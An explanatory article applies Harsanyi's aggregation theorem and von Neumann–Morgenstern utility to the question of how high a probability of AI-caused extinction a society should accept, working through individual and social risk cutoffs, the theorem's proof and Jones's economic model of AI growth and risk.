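# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and how much risk of AI catastrophe a society should accept

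## What does it mean for a society to accept a chance of AI catastrophe?

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in welfare economics, the part of economics that compares states of society as better or worse. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, the value of an option to society is a weighted sum of its value to each member. The theorem covers options with uncertain results, so it is relevant to how high a probability of disaster a society should accept in return for the possible benefits of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) presents this as a problem for a benevolent planner deciding the highest probability of human extinction worth tolerating for faster economic growth. According to the same paper, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, who run companies that build such systems,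 have mentioned probabilities of about 10 to 25%. Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave a much lower figure, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points to their estimate of the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100.

### The deployment gamble

Suppose a society can either keep the status quo or deploy a powerful AI. If it deploys the AI, then with probability δ (the Greek letter delta) the AI kills everyone alive, and with probability 1 − δ it brings a good outcome, with more wealth and better medicine. "Catastrophe" here means only the death of everyone alive.

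Each person attaches a number, a utility, to each of the three outcomes: S to the status quo, G to the good outcome, and 0 to catastrophe. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For deployment that comes to (1 − δ) × G + δ × 0, or simply (1 − δ)G. A person who goes by expected utility therefore prefers deployment when (1 − δ)G is greater than S, which is the same as

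δ < 1 − S/G.

The right-hand side is the person's cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which deployment is still worth it to them. Someone with S = 0.65 and G = 1 has a cutoff of 1 − 0.65 = 35%. For them, deployment has an expected utility of 0.80 at δ = 20%, which is better than the status quo's 0.65, and 0.60 at δ = 40%, which is worse.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to picturing AI risk as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In Amodei's view, the size of the risk depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them. The gamble is compatible with most of this objection, since δ is the probability of disaster at the moment of decision, and the cutoff is the level to which developers have to reduce it. But the gamble leaves out a real society's option to wait. Say that δ is 20% today, that five years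 of safety work would cut it to 2%, and that the delay lowers G from 1 to 0.95. The person in the example gets 0.80 from deploying now and 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.93 from deploying later. Both are better than the 0.65 from never deploying. A δ below the cutoff shows only that deploying is better than never deploying, so the cutoff gives the maximum acceptable risk but not the best time to deploy.

### What the utilities mean

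The numbers S and G come from a theory that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theory is about choices between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Deployment is a lottery, and so is the status quo, which has a single outcome with probability 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences among lotteries obey four axioms, then some function assigns a utility to each outcome so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Economists call this function a vNM utility function.

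Two of the axioms ensure that the person's preferences form a ranking. Completeness requires that the person can compare any two lotteries, even if only to be indifferent between them, and transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A third axiom, independence, requires that mixing the same possibility into two options, with the same probability, leave the preference between them unchanged. For example, if a person prefers deployment to the status quo, adding a 1% chance of an asteroid strike to both should not reverse that preference.

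The remaining axiom, continuity, matters most here. If someone prefers the good outcome to the status quo and the status quo to catastrophe, continuity requires that they be indifferent between the status quo and some gamble between the good outcome and catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe in that gamble is the cutoff. Someone who holds that no gain could justify any chance of human extinction rejects continuity and has no positive cutoff. The usual reply is that people risk their lives by crossing busy roads for trivial errands. This shows that they accept some risk of their own death for a small gain, but whether they should treat the death of everyone in the same way is more open to dispute.

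So S = 0.65 means that the person is indifferent between life as it is and a lottery with a 65% chance of the good outcome and a 35% chance of catastrophe. This describes the person's choices and does not by itself mean that their present life is 65% as happy as the good one.

The scale is also partly a matter of convention. As Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out, one can replace a vNM utility function U by aU + b, with a any positive number and b any number, and the new function represents the same preferences. No other change keeps the expected-utility formula intact. Temperature works likewise, with Celsius and Fahrenheit differing in the size of a degree and the position of zero. Multiply the utilities in the example by 20 and add 10, and catastrophe, status quo and good outcome become 10, 23 and 30. The short formula would now give 1 − 23/30,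 about 23%, which is wrong, because it relies on catastrophe sitting at zero. The general version is

cutoff = (G − S) / (G − C),

where C is the utility of catastrophe. It gives 7/20 = 35% as before, and it comes out the same on every permissible scale. Nothing in the theory, though, lines up one person's scale with another's. If a second person also has S = 0.65 and G = 1, the two have the same cutoff, and it does not follow that they have equally much to lose.

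### Why people's cutoffs differ

People who agree on every fact about an AI can still have very different cutoffs, partly because their attitudes to risk differ. A risk-averse person prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. In vNM terms, each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, and economists often measure how quickly this added utility shrinks with the risk-aversion coefficient γ (gamma). Doubling a person's consumption halves the value to them of one more dollar if γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), and cuts it to a quarter if γ = 2. Given an even chance of living on $50,000 or $200,000 a year, an average of $125,000, a person with γ = 1 would accept as little as a sure $100,000 instead, and a person with γ = 2 as little as $80,000.

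For γ above 1 utility has an upper bound that no amount of wealth can pass, a fact on which the economist Charles Jones built much of a model of AI growth and extinction risk. A small calculation shows how much it can matter. Assume, purely for the arithmetic, that a life on $500 a year is no better than death, so that utility is zero there. The utility of consuming c dollars a year is then ln(c/500) for γ = 1 and, up to scale, 1 − 500/c for γ = 2. The resulting cutoffs depend on present consumption and on how much the good outcome multiplies it:

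| Consumption now | γ | Doubling | Hundredfold rise | Unlimited rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 | 23% | 67% | approaches 100% |
| $50,000 | 1 | 13% | 50% | approaches 100% |
| $5,000 | 2 | 5.3% | 9.9% | 10% |
| $50,000 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.99% | 1% |

The richer person in each pair is more cautious, because a life that is already comfortable has less room for improvement and just as much to lose. The exact percentages depend heavily on the invented $500 figure. Lowering it to $50 reduces the 13% in the second row to 9%.

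The effect of age on the cutoff depends on what the AI's benefits are and when they arrive. Older people have fewer years to lose but also fewer years in which to enjoy the gains. If utility is proportional to years of life and the AI makes every year 25% better, the years cancel out of S/G and everybody has a cutoff of 20%. If the AI instead adds twenty years to each life, an 80-year-old with eight years left has a cutoff of 71%, and a 30-year-old with fifty left has a cutoff of 29%. If the benefits take ten years to arrive, the 80-year-old expects none of them and should refuse any risk.

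A person's cutoff also depends on their share of the gains. A shareholder in an AI company may expect a very large G. A translator who expects AI to destroy the trade may put the "good" outcome at 0.60 and the status quo at 0.65. The translator's cutoff is then negative, so they would vote against deployment even if it were perfectly safe. Policy can change these cutoffs. Someone with S = 0.95 and G = 1 has a cutoff of 5%, and if a promise to share the profits raised G to 1.2 on the same scale, the cutoff would rise to 21%.

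### From many cutoffs to one

Mountaineers can each apply their own cutoff, because anyone who thinks a climb is too dangerous can stay at home. But nobody can opt out of the risk of an AI that kills everyone, so whatever risk δ a society takes, its cautious members face it too.

People with different cutoffs can still agree on whether to deploy. Imagine a society of three people with cutoffs of 5%, 35% and 60%. If δ is 3%, all three prefer deployment, and if it is 70%, all three prefer the status quo. The Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, requires society to follow such unanimous preferences. If δ is between 5% and 60%, the three disagree and the principle doesn't apply. Giving everyone a veto over deployment would set the social cutoff at 5%, majority voting would set it at 35%, and leaving the decision to whoever owns the AI might well set it at 60%. Even if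 society doesn't choose a cutoff explicitly, its decision to deploy or hold back will imply one. Harsanyi's theorem offers a way to derive the cutoff from the preferences of all the members, including those whom a vote would override.

The unanimity in this example is *ex ante*, meaning that it concerns what people prefer before anyone knows how things will turn out. One can also judge *ex post*, by the outcomes themselves. The three people agree completely here too, since each would be better off in the good outcome than in the status quo, and worse off dead. But that agreement does not settle whether to take the gamble, because deployment might lead to either outcome. As Mongin and Pivato describe it, the ex post approach has to combine the Pareto principle with a separate principle for how society should decide under uncertainty, while the ex ante approach relies on the members' own attitudes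 to risk. They add that the two approaches are compatible when everyone uses the same probabilities, but conflict when each person has their own. The three people in the example agree on δ, whereas people's actual estimates of the risk from AI differ widely.

In other fields, authorities publish single figures for risks that people have little power to refuse. *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, collects many of them. Under US aviation guidance, failures classed as catastrophic should have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The US nuclear regulator aims for a power plant to add less than 0.1% to the background risk of early death or cancer. These figures show that a public body can set a numerical limit on risk, but they are rates for repeated or continuing activities and do not convert directly into a limit for a gamble that a society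 takes once.

### Who decides now

In practice, the companies that train the most capable models largely decide how much risk everyone else runs. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". The accord formalises self-regulation by the industry, as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), though this may change when the Democrats take control of Congress in January. A US government testing centre sees some models before release, under agreements of May 2026 that the consultancy EY describes as voluntary. Stelling, Murray and colleagues reviewed the published safety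 policies of twelve AI companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and found none that expressed its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity or documented how it would set one. OpenAI's policy defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but did not say what chance of that would be acceptable. That was the position in December 2025, and more recent statements from the laboratories have stayed qualitative. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes structured, evidence-based arguments about risk as an aspiration, and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. No government appears to have published a maximum probability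 of AI catastrophe either; Basu's account of the White House accord mentions audits, outside evaluators and board oversight, but no number. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) recommends limits that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce, on the ground that a company judging its own systems may underestimate the risk, deliberately or not, to stay below the limit.

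## What does Harsanyi's theorem say, and why is it true?

Harsanyi's theorem is about a group of people and a single ranking of lotteries that someone makes on the group's behalf. "Society" means whoever makes that ranking, for instance a government, or a planner imagined for the sake of argument. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, lists other cases that might fit, including a family deciding for its members and an AI agent acting for several humans. The members and society rank the same lotteries, and they agree on the probabilities. The theorem has three premises:

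1. Each member's preferences among lotteries satisfy the vNM axioms.
2. Society's preferences among those lotteries satisfy the axioms too.
3. Society follows its members when they agree. If all of them are indifferent between two lotteries, so is society (Pareto indifference). If at least one member prefers the first lottery and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first (strict Pareto).

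The first two premises guarantee that vNM utility functions exist, U₁ to Uₙ for the n members and W for society. Write Uᵢ(p) for the expected utility of lottery p to member i, and W(p) for its expected utility to society. Then, as Mongin and Pivato state the result, there are positive numbers a₁, …, aₙ and a number b such that, for every lottery p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

The numbers a₁ to aₙ are the weights. The constant b shifts the zero of society's scale and doesn't affect any choice. None of the premises involves adding one person's utility to another's, so the proof has to show why a sum follows from them.

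### A society of two

Suppose only two people, A and B, face the deployment gamble. Both assign utility 1 to the good outcome and 0 to catastrophe, but A assigns 0.65 to the status quo and B assigns 0.98. A's cutoff is therefore 35% and B's is 2%. Both want to deploy when δ is below 2%, and both want to hold back when it is above 35%. By strict Pareto, society must also prefer deployment at exactly 2%, where B is indifferent and A prefers it, and the status quo at exactly 35%, where A is indifferent and B prefers it. So the social cutoff must lie strictly between 2% and 35%.

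Now bring in the weighted sum. Society's scale is a matter of convention, so let W also run from 0 for catastrophe to 1 for the good outcome. The two weights then add up to 1 and b is zero. If a is the weight on A, the status quo is worth 0.65a + 0.98(1 − a) to society, and

social cutoff = 1 − [0.65a + 0.98(1 − a)] = 0.02 + 0.33a.

A social cutoff of 10% requires a = 0.08/0.33, which is a weight of about 0.24 on A and 0.76 on B.

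Society could choose 10% or any other cutoff between 2% and 35% and find positive weights to match it, so for this one decision the theorem adds nothing to unanimity. It starts to constrain society when there is a second decision. Suppose a second AI, built only for medical research, brings the same kind of risk and a good outcome worth 0.85 to A and 0.99 to B. A would accept a risk of up to 24% for it and B up to 1%, and unanimity alone would allow society any cutoff in between. But a society that chose 10% for the first AI has already fixed its weights. It values the second AI's good outcome at 0.24 × 0.85 + 0.76 × 0.99, or about 0.956, against 0.90 for the status quo, so its cutoff for the second AI must be about 5.9%.

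### Where the addition comes from

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, trace the sum to a comparison between two coin tosses. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, both dislike coconuts, and each cares only about their own fruit. In the first toss, heads gives both of them the fruit they like and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Ann has a 50% chance of an apple either way, and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so by Pareto indifference society is too. Since society goes by expected utility, this means that

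½W(both) + ½W(neither) = ½W(Ann only) + ½W(Bob only).

If we set W(neither) to zero and multiply both sides by two, the social value of pleasing both Ann and Bob equals the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone. Social value must be a sum of individual values because the social ranking cannot depend on whether people get lucky together or separately.

The full proof applies the same idea to all lotteries at once. A short version in Coulhon and Mongin's *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities* (1989) begins by replacing each lottery with a list of each member's expected utility. In the society of two, the status quo becomes (0.65, 0.98), the certain good outcome (1, 1), certain catastrophe (0, 0), and deployment at risk δ becomes (1 − δ, 1 − δ).

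If two lotteries have the same list, every member is indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference society is too. W therefore depends only on the list, which means that W(p) = F(U₁(p), …, Uₙ(p)) for some function F. Any other fact about a lottery, such as which company built the AI, can matter to society only if it changes some member's expected utility.

The next step uses the vNM axioms. Let a random device pick lottery p with probability λ and lottery q with probability 1 − λ. Each member's expected utility from this arrangement is λ times their utility from p plus 1 − λ times their utility from q, so the list for the mixture is the same mixture of the two lists. Society is an expected-utility maximiser too, so its values mix in the same way. For any two lists u and v,

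F(λu + (1 − λ)v) = λF(u) + (1 − λ)F(v).

A function with this property is a weighted sum plus a constant. To see why, we can treat a list from the middle of the available ones as the new zero, measure all other lists as differences from it, and subtract a constant from F so that F is zero there. Mixing a list u with the zero list then gives F(λu) = λF(u), so scaling a list scales its social value by the same factor. Mixing u and v half and half gives F(½u + ½v) = ½F(u) + ½F(v). By the scaling rule, the left-hand side equals ½F(u + v), so F(u + v) = F(u) + F(v). If u + v is larger than any list that a real lottery produces, we can scale it down until a lottery does produce it, apply F, and scale the result back up.

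So F preserves both scaling and addition. Any list is a sum of one-person lists, in which person i has some amount of utility and everyone else has zero. If aᵢ is the social value of one unit for person i alone, F(u) equals a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ. Restoring the original zero adds the constant b.

In the society of two, we can calculate the weights from society's choices. Moving from the status quo, (0.65, 0.98), to deployment at a 2% risk, (0.98, 0.98), raises A's utility by 0.33 and leaves B's unchanged. A society with a 10% cutoff values the status quo at 0.90 and deployment at 0.98, a rise of 0.08, so A's weight is 0.08/0.33, the same 0.24 as before. The weight is positive because A prefers deployment at this risk and B is indifferent, so strict Pareto requires society to prefer it too.

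That shortcut to the signs works only if, for each member, some choice affects that member alone. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, prove the general case with geometry. They record each possible switch between two lotteries as a list of n + 1 changes, society's first and then each member's. These lists and their multiples form a flat surface through the origin. The two Pareto conditions keep this surface out of a forbidden region, made up of every list except all zeros in which no member loses and society does not gain. A theorem about convex sets then gives a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space, that contains all the possible changes and has the forbidden region strictly on one side. The hyperplane's equation makes society's change a weighted sum of the members' changes, and the weights are all positive because the hyperplane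 does not touch the forbidden region.

### What happens without each premise

Pareto indifference alone implies that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, but not that the weights are positive. Hänni points out that a society whose utility is minus the sum of its members' utilities also satisfies Pareto indifference. If A and B lived in such a society, it would rank certain extinction highest.

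Strict Pareto alone does not even imply that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. In De Meyer and Mongin's counterexample, two people have exactly opposed preferences, so strict Pareto never applies and society can rank lotteries by something neither person cares about. Adding Pareto indifference rules this out, because it requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are.

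How much agreement the second condition requires also matters. A weaker version makes society follow its members only when all of them strictly prefer the same lottery. De Meyer and Mongin show that one person who is indifferent to everything can prevent this version from ever applying. If there is only one other member, society could then satisfy both Pareto indifference and the weaker condition while reversing all of that member's preferences. Strict Pareto avoids this because it still applies when some members are indifferent.

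Without the premise that society obeys the vNM axioms, the members' utilities still determine society's ranking, but society need not add them. It could, for example, multiply A's expected utility by B's and choose the lottery with the larger product. In the deployment gamble, this rule never goes against a unanimous preference, and it gives a cutoff of about 20%. Only the second premise excludes this rule, which violates the independence axiom.

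### When society's choices fix the weights

Suppose that A has a twin with the same utility function. The twins' weights then affect society's ranking only through their sum, so weights of 0.12 each give the same ranking as 0.20 and 0.04, or 0.30 and −0.06. Strict Pareto guarantees that some set of positive weights represents the ranking, but it does not rule out other sets that include a negative weight.

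For given utility functions, the weights are unique if, for each member, there is a pair of lotteries between which only that member has a preference. Economists call this condition independent prospects. It holds in the society of two because the cutoffs differ. Only A has a preference between the status quo and deployment at a 2% risk, and only B has a preference between the status quo and deployment at a 35% risk.

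With three or more people, the deployment gamble is too simple to satisfy the condition. Suppose three people have cutoffs of 5%, 35% and 60%, and each assigns a utility of 0 to catastrophe and 1 to the good outcome. The second person's utility function is then 5/11 of the first person's plus 6/11 of the third's. Lowering the second person's weight by 0.11 while raising the first's by 0.05 and the third's by 0.06 therefore changes no social choice. Three outcomes are too few to isolate each of three people's preferences. To infer a weight for each member of a society of millions from its choices, we would need a great many outcomes that affect one person at a time, such as a change in a single person's income or health.

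### Why the weights are not a measure of importance

The weights 0.24 and 0.76 depend on the scales chosen for A's and B's utilities, so they don't show that B counts about three times as much as A. The vNM axioms also permit a scale for B that runs from 0 to 3.125 instead of 0 to 1, with the status quo at 3.0625. B's preferences and society's stay the same, but each unit on B's scale is now smaller, so B's weight falls to 0.24, the same as A's. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, one can always choose units that make every weight 1, so that society's utility is a plain sum. Any society that satisfies the premises can therefore be given equal weights in this sense, even one that hardly cares about A.

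We can't say that A and B count equally without knowing how a unit on A's scale compares with a unit on B's, and no premise of the theorem compares one person with another. Harsanyi acknowledged this gap in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), where the theorem first appeared. According to Mongin and Pivato, he accepted there that each observer brings their own set of utility functions and so their own weighting of individuals. By 1977 he proposed choosing utility functions that make the weights equal. Mongin and Pivato object that nothing in the theorem justifies this choice, and they regret that he gave up his earlier view.

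Equal weights need a further assumption, and economists have proposed several. The original theorem takes one fixed set of utility functions as given, while Coulhon and Mongin consider how society's ranking would change if its members had different ones. They require the social value of an option to depend only on its list of utilities, whichever functions produced the list, and to stay the same if people swap functions with one another. Equal weights then follow, but this requires a utility of 0.65 to mean the same thing whoever has it, a comparison between people that the original theorem doesn't need. Even then, showing that the numbers measure people's welfare takes a separate argument.

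Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive a definite scale from their axioms. Each person's worst outcome gets 0 and their best gets 1, and society adds up the results with equal weights. A and B already have such scales, so their social cutoff would be the average of 35% and 2%, or 18.5%. But the cutoff depends on which outcomes set the end points. One version of the rule uses only the available outcomes, and another uses all possible outcomes. Suppose some unavailable outcome would be twice as good for A as the good outcome, and no better for B. Under the second version, A's other utilities halve and the social cutoff drops from 18.5% to 13%, though neither person has changed their mind about the gamble.

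### The impartial observer

Two years before the theorem, Harsanyi gave a different argument for adding utilities, in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953). It asks what someone would choose for a society without knowing which member they would be. In the developed version, this observer treats each of the n positions as equally likely and imagines occupying it with that member's own preferences. A choice for society is then a lottery over lives. If the observer obeys the vNM axioms, the value of that lottery is the average of the members' utilities, which looks like the equal weighting that the 1955 theorem lacks. But the observer has to compare being A in one outcome with being B in another, and it is not clear that anyone could do this. Mongin and Pivato give the example of Alice, who can take on some features of Cleopatra or Shakespeare but presumably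 not all of them. The philosopher John Rawls objected to the equal probabilities, which rest only on the observer's ignorance. The average also depends on the observer's own attitude to risk, so two impartial observers could recommend different cutoffs. Harsanyi thought that the 1955 theorem gave less information about morality but rested on "much weaker—almost trivial—philosophical assumptions".

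### The gap in the proof and its repair

The 1955 paper used only Pareto indifference in its main argument and mentioned a stronger condition in a footnote. Its proof was incomplete because, as d'Aspremont and Mongin explain in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2008), Harsanyi took independent prospects for granted. The last step of the proof needs this assumption, since it defines each weight as the social value of one unit of utility for one person alone. If two members get the same utility from every lottery, no lottery gives a unit to one without the other, and that value is undefined. The theorem's conclusion still holds, because F is linear on the lists of utilities that lotteries produce and can be extended linearly to the remaining lists. In this case there is more than one such extension, so the weights are not unique.

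Nobody showed this in print for more than twenty years. Domotor in 1979 and Border in 1981 proved the theorem without independent prospects. Coulhon and Mongin call Harsanyi's original argument "faulty" and find another mistake in his 1977 restatement. In 1983 Resnik published what he took to be a counterexample. A year later Fishburn, in *On Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem*, gave a general proof and showed that the weights can all be zero or positive if society ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever everyone does. De Meyer and Mongin's 1995 proof covers all these versions of the Pareto principle with one short geometric argument. The theorem itself is no longer in dispute.

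### If society follows unanimity only approximately

The theorem assumes that society never overrules a unanimous public, but a real government sometimes will, if only slightly or by mistake. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that the theorem's conclusion still holds approximately when these violations are small. Suppose that whenever every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, society's utility for the first falls short of its utility for the second by at most some small number ε (epsilon). Then some weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights, is always within ε/2 of society's utility. Conversely, if society's utility is always within ε/2 of such a sum, society never violates unanimity by more than ε.

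Suppose A and B's society sets its cutoff at 1%, below the 2% of its more cautious member. It then refuses deployment at risks between 1% and 2%, even though both members want it. On society's scale from 0 to 1, the status quo is now worth 0.99. Deployment at a 2% risk, which A prefers to the status quo and B finds just as good, is worth 0.98. That difference of 0.01 is the largest violation in this society, so its utility function lies within 0.005 of a weighted sum. The nearest weighted sum puts all the weight on B and none on A. To guarantee everyone a positive weight, Nascimento needs a more demanding condition.

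The result relaxes only the Pareto principle, so the members and society must all still obey the vNM axioms exactly. It is also uninformative if ε is as large as society's whole range of utilities, as in one of Nascimento's examples, where two people have exactly opposed preferences and society's ranking depends on a difference between two outcomes that neither of them cares about.

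## What limit on AI risk follows when people's own limits differ?

Harsanyi's theorem turns individual cutoffs into a social one with a few lines of algebra. Write Sᵢ and Gᵢ for person i's utilities from the status quo and the good outcome, and set the value of catastrophe to society at 0, as it is for each person. The status quo is then worth a₁S₁ + … + aₙSₙ to society, or ΣaᵢSᵢ for short, where Σ (the Greek letter sigma) stands for a sum over everyone. Deployment at risk δ is worth (1 − δ)ΣaᵢGᵢ. The two are equally good when δ equals

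δ* = 1 − ΣaᵢSᵢ / ΣaᵢGᵢ,

which is the social cutoff. It has the same form as a single person's cutoff, 1 − S/G, with society's totals in place of one person's utilities.

A second version of the formula is easier to interpret. If δᵢ is person i's own cutoff, then Gᵢ − Sᵢ = δᵢGᵢ, and substituting this into the first version gives

δ* = Σ(aᵢGᵢ)δᵢ / ΣaᵢGᵢ.

The social cutoff is therefore an average of the individual cutoffs, weighted by aᵢGᵢ. This product, which we can call person i's stake, is how much higher social utility is if person i gets the good outcome than if they die. The weight aᵢ depends on the units of person i's utility, but the stake does not, because halving the unit doubles Gᵢ and halves aᵢ.

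### An average weighted by stakes

If the three people in the society have cutoffs of 5%, 35% and 60% and equal stakes, the social cutoff is (5 + 35 + 60)/3, or 33.3%. Like any average with positive weights, it lies between the lowest and highest individual cutoffs.

No single member can veto deployment. This society deploys the AI at a risk of 20%, although its most cautious member would accept only 5%. In a larger society, one person makes very little difference. If a million people have equal stakes and cutoffs of 10%, and one of them lowers theirs to zero, the social cutoff falls by a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point.

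The social cutoff can also go against a majority. At a risk of 34%, the second and third members prefer deployment and would win a vote. With G = 1 for everyone, the second gains 0.01 from deployment and the third gains 0.26, but the first loses 0.29, so the total falls by 0.02 and society does not deploy. A vote depends only on whether each person's cutoff is above or below the risk, whereas the total under the theorem also depends on how far above or below it is. If the third member's cutoff rose from 60% to 90%, the median cutoff would stay at 35%, but the social cutoff would rise to 43.3%.

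People with larger stakes pull the average more strongly towards their own cutoff. Doubling the stake of the most cautious member, whose cutoff stays at 5%, lowers the social cutoff from 33.3% to 26.3%. But stakes and cutoffs often change together. Suppose the third member, who has S = 0.4, learns that the good outcome would be twice as good for them as they had thought. Their G rises from 1 to 2, which doubles their stake and raises their cutoff from 60% to 80%. With the other members unchanged from the original example, the social cutoff rises from 33.3% to 50%. If a person's present life improves instead, their cutoff falls and their stake stays the same. So people who expect enormous benefits from AI can have far more influence on the result than people who are content with what they have.

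### Jones's model of a single representative person

To put figures on the cutoffs, we need a model of what AI might do for people. Economists have widely used the one in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) as a starting point. Everyone in it has the same consumption and the same attitude to risk, so the size of the population cancels out and the social cutoff is the cutoff of one representative person.

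Jones first imagines an AI that society can run for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g and brings a probability of extinction, written here as h to keep it apart from the one-off risk δ. (Jones uses δ for both.) All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount forever. If consumption is c, its utility is u(c), and u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit, then another year of AI brings a gain of g × c × u′(c) and an expected loss of h × u(c). Society should continue until the two are equal, which happens when

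v(c) = g/h, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. For the United States, Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of $10 million, which is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. Dividing this by the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left gives $250,000 a year, about six times the average consumption of $40,000.

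With g = 10% and h = 1%, the AI should run until v, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, rises from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on the risk-aversion coefficient γ. Under logarithmic utility (γ = 1), v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold. This takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. With γ = 2, v rises in proportion to consumption, so growth of 57% is enough, and the AI runs for 4.5 years at a total risk of 4%. With γ = 3, it runs for 2.4 years at a risk of 2%. If h is 2%, the threshold g/h falls to 5, which is below the present v of 6, and society should not switch the AI on under any of the three values of γ. Jones made up both values of h for illustration, but under logarithmic utility the choice between them changes the acceptable risk from 33% to zero.

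A second model avoids this difficulty by solving for the acceptable risk instead of assuming one. It specifies S and G in the deployment gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once (a "singularity"), and mortality either stays the same or halves. Deployment also carries a one-time probability δ that everyone dies that day.

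If we leave births aside, S and G are the expected lifetime utilities of a person who discounts the future by 1% a year. Setting present consumption to 1, Jones's formula for γ above 1 is

U = ū/(0.01 + m) − 1/[(γ − 1)(0.01 + m + (γ − 1)g)],

where m is the death rate, g is the growth rate, and ū is the upper bound on utility in any one year. For γ = 2, a year of life is worth six years' consumption today if ū = 7. The status quo comes to 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325, and the good outcome with 10% growth to 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Jones's results for all the cases are:

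| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The formula also shows why unlimited wealth adds so little in the lower two rows. In the calculation for γ = 2, the first term, 350, is the utility of a lifetime at the upper bound, and the status quo is only 25 short of it. Infinite consumption can add at most those 25 units, which gives a cutoff of 25/350, or 7.1%. Lower mortality raises the first term itself. Halving the death rate reduces the denominator from 0.02 to 0.015, so a lifetime at the bound is worth a third more, and that alone justifies a risk of 25%. In Jones's words, mortality gains are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Discount rates below the 1% used here change some of the cutoffs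 drastically, especially when AI lengthens lives.

All these figures are from the November 2023 working paper, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Jones summarises the article in slides in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He gives 33% for logarithmic utility and about 25% for γ = 3 with halved mortality, matching the working paper. But for γ = 2 or 3 without the mortality gain, he gives "2% or less", which fits the earlier 1.9% for γ = 3 but not the 4.9% for γ = 2. He does not explain the difference in the slides. It could come from a revised calculation or loose rounding, so the 4.9% is best treated as a figure from the 2023 version.

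### Who would disagree with the representative person

Jones remarks in the working paper that people with different consumption or different values of γ "will feel very differently about using A.I." The rich and the very risk-averse should be more cautious. If everyone has γ = 2 and faces the same growth rates, the same formula gives a cutoff of 21% for someone on $10,000, 10% for someone on $20,000, 4.9% for someone on the average $40,000 and 2.4% for someone on $80,000.

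In a May 2024 interview published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones concludes from this that poor countries may be readier than rich ones to take risks with AI, and that the entrepreneurs who design the systems may tolerate more risk than the average person. Jones does not address what a society containing all these people should do. The working paper treats each value of γ as a separate society in which everyone agrees.

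### Three citizens

Suppose instead that the three values of γ belong to three citizens of one society. All three consume the same amount today and value a year of life at six times that amount. The AI brings 10% growth and no change in mortality, so their cutoffs are 35%, 4.9% and 1.9%. To average these cutoffs, we need to know the citizens' stakes. Measuring those stakes requires a common scale for the citizens' utilities, which the theorem does not provide.

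One candidate is to set everyone's G to 1, so that the good outcome is worth equally much to each citizen, counting from death. The stakes are then equal, and the social cutoff is the plain average:

(35 + 4.9 + 1.9)/3 = 13.9%.

Peitler and Schlag's rule, which sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1, gives the same answer here if the gamble's three outcomes are the only ones included.

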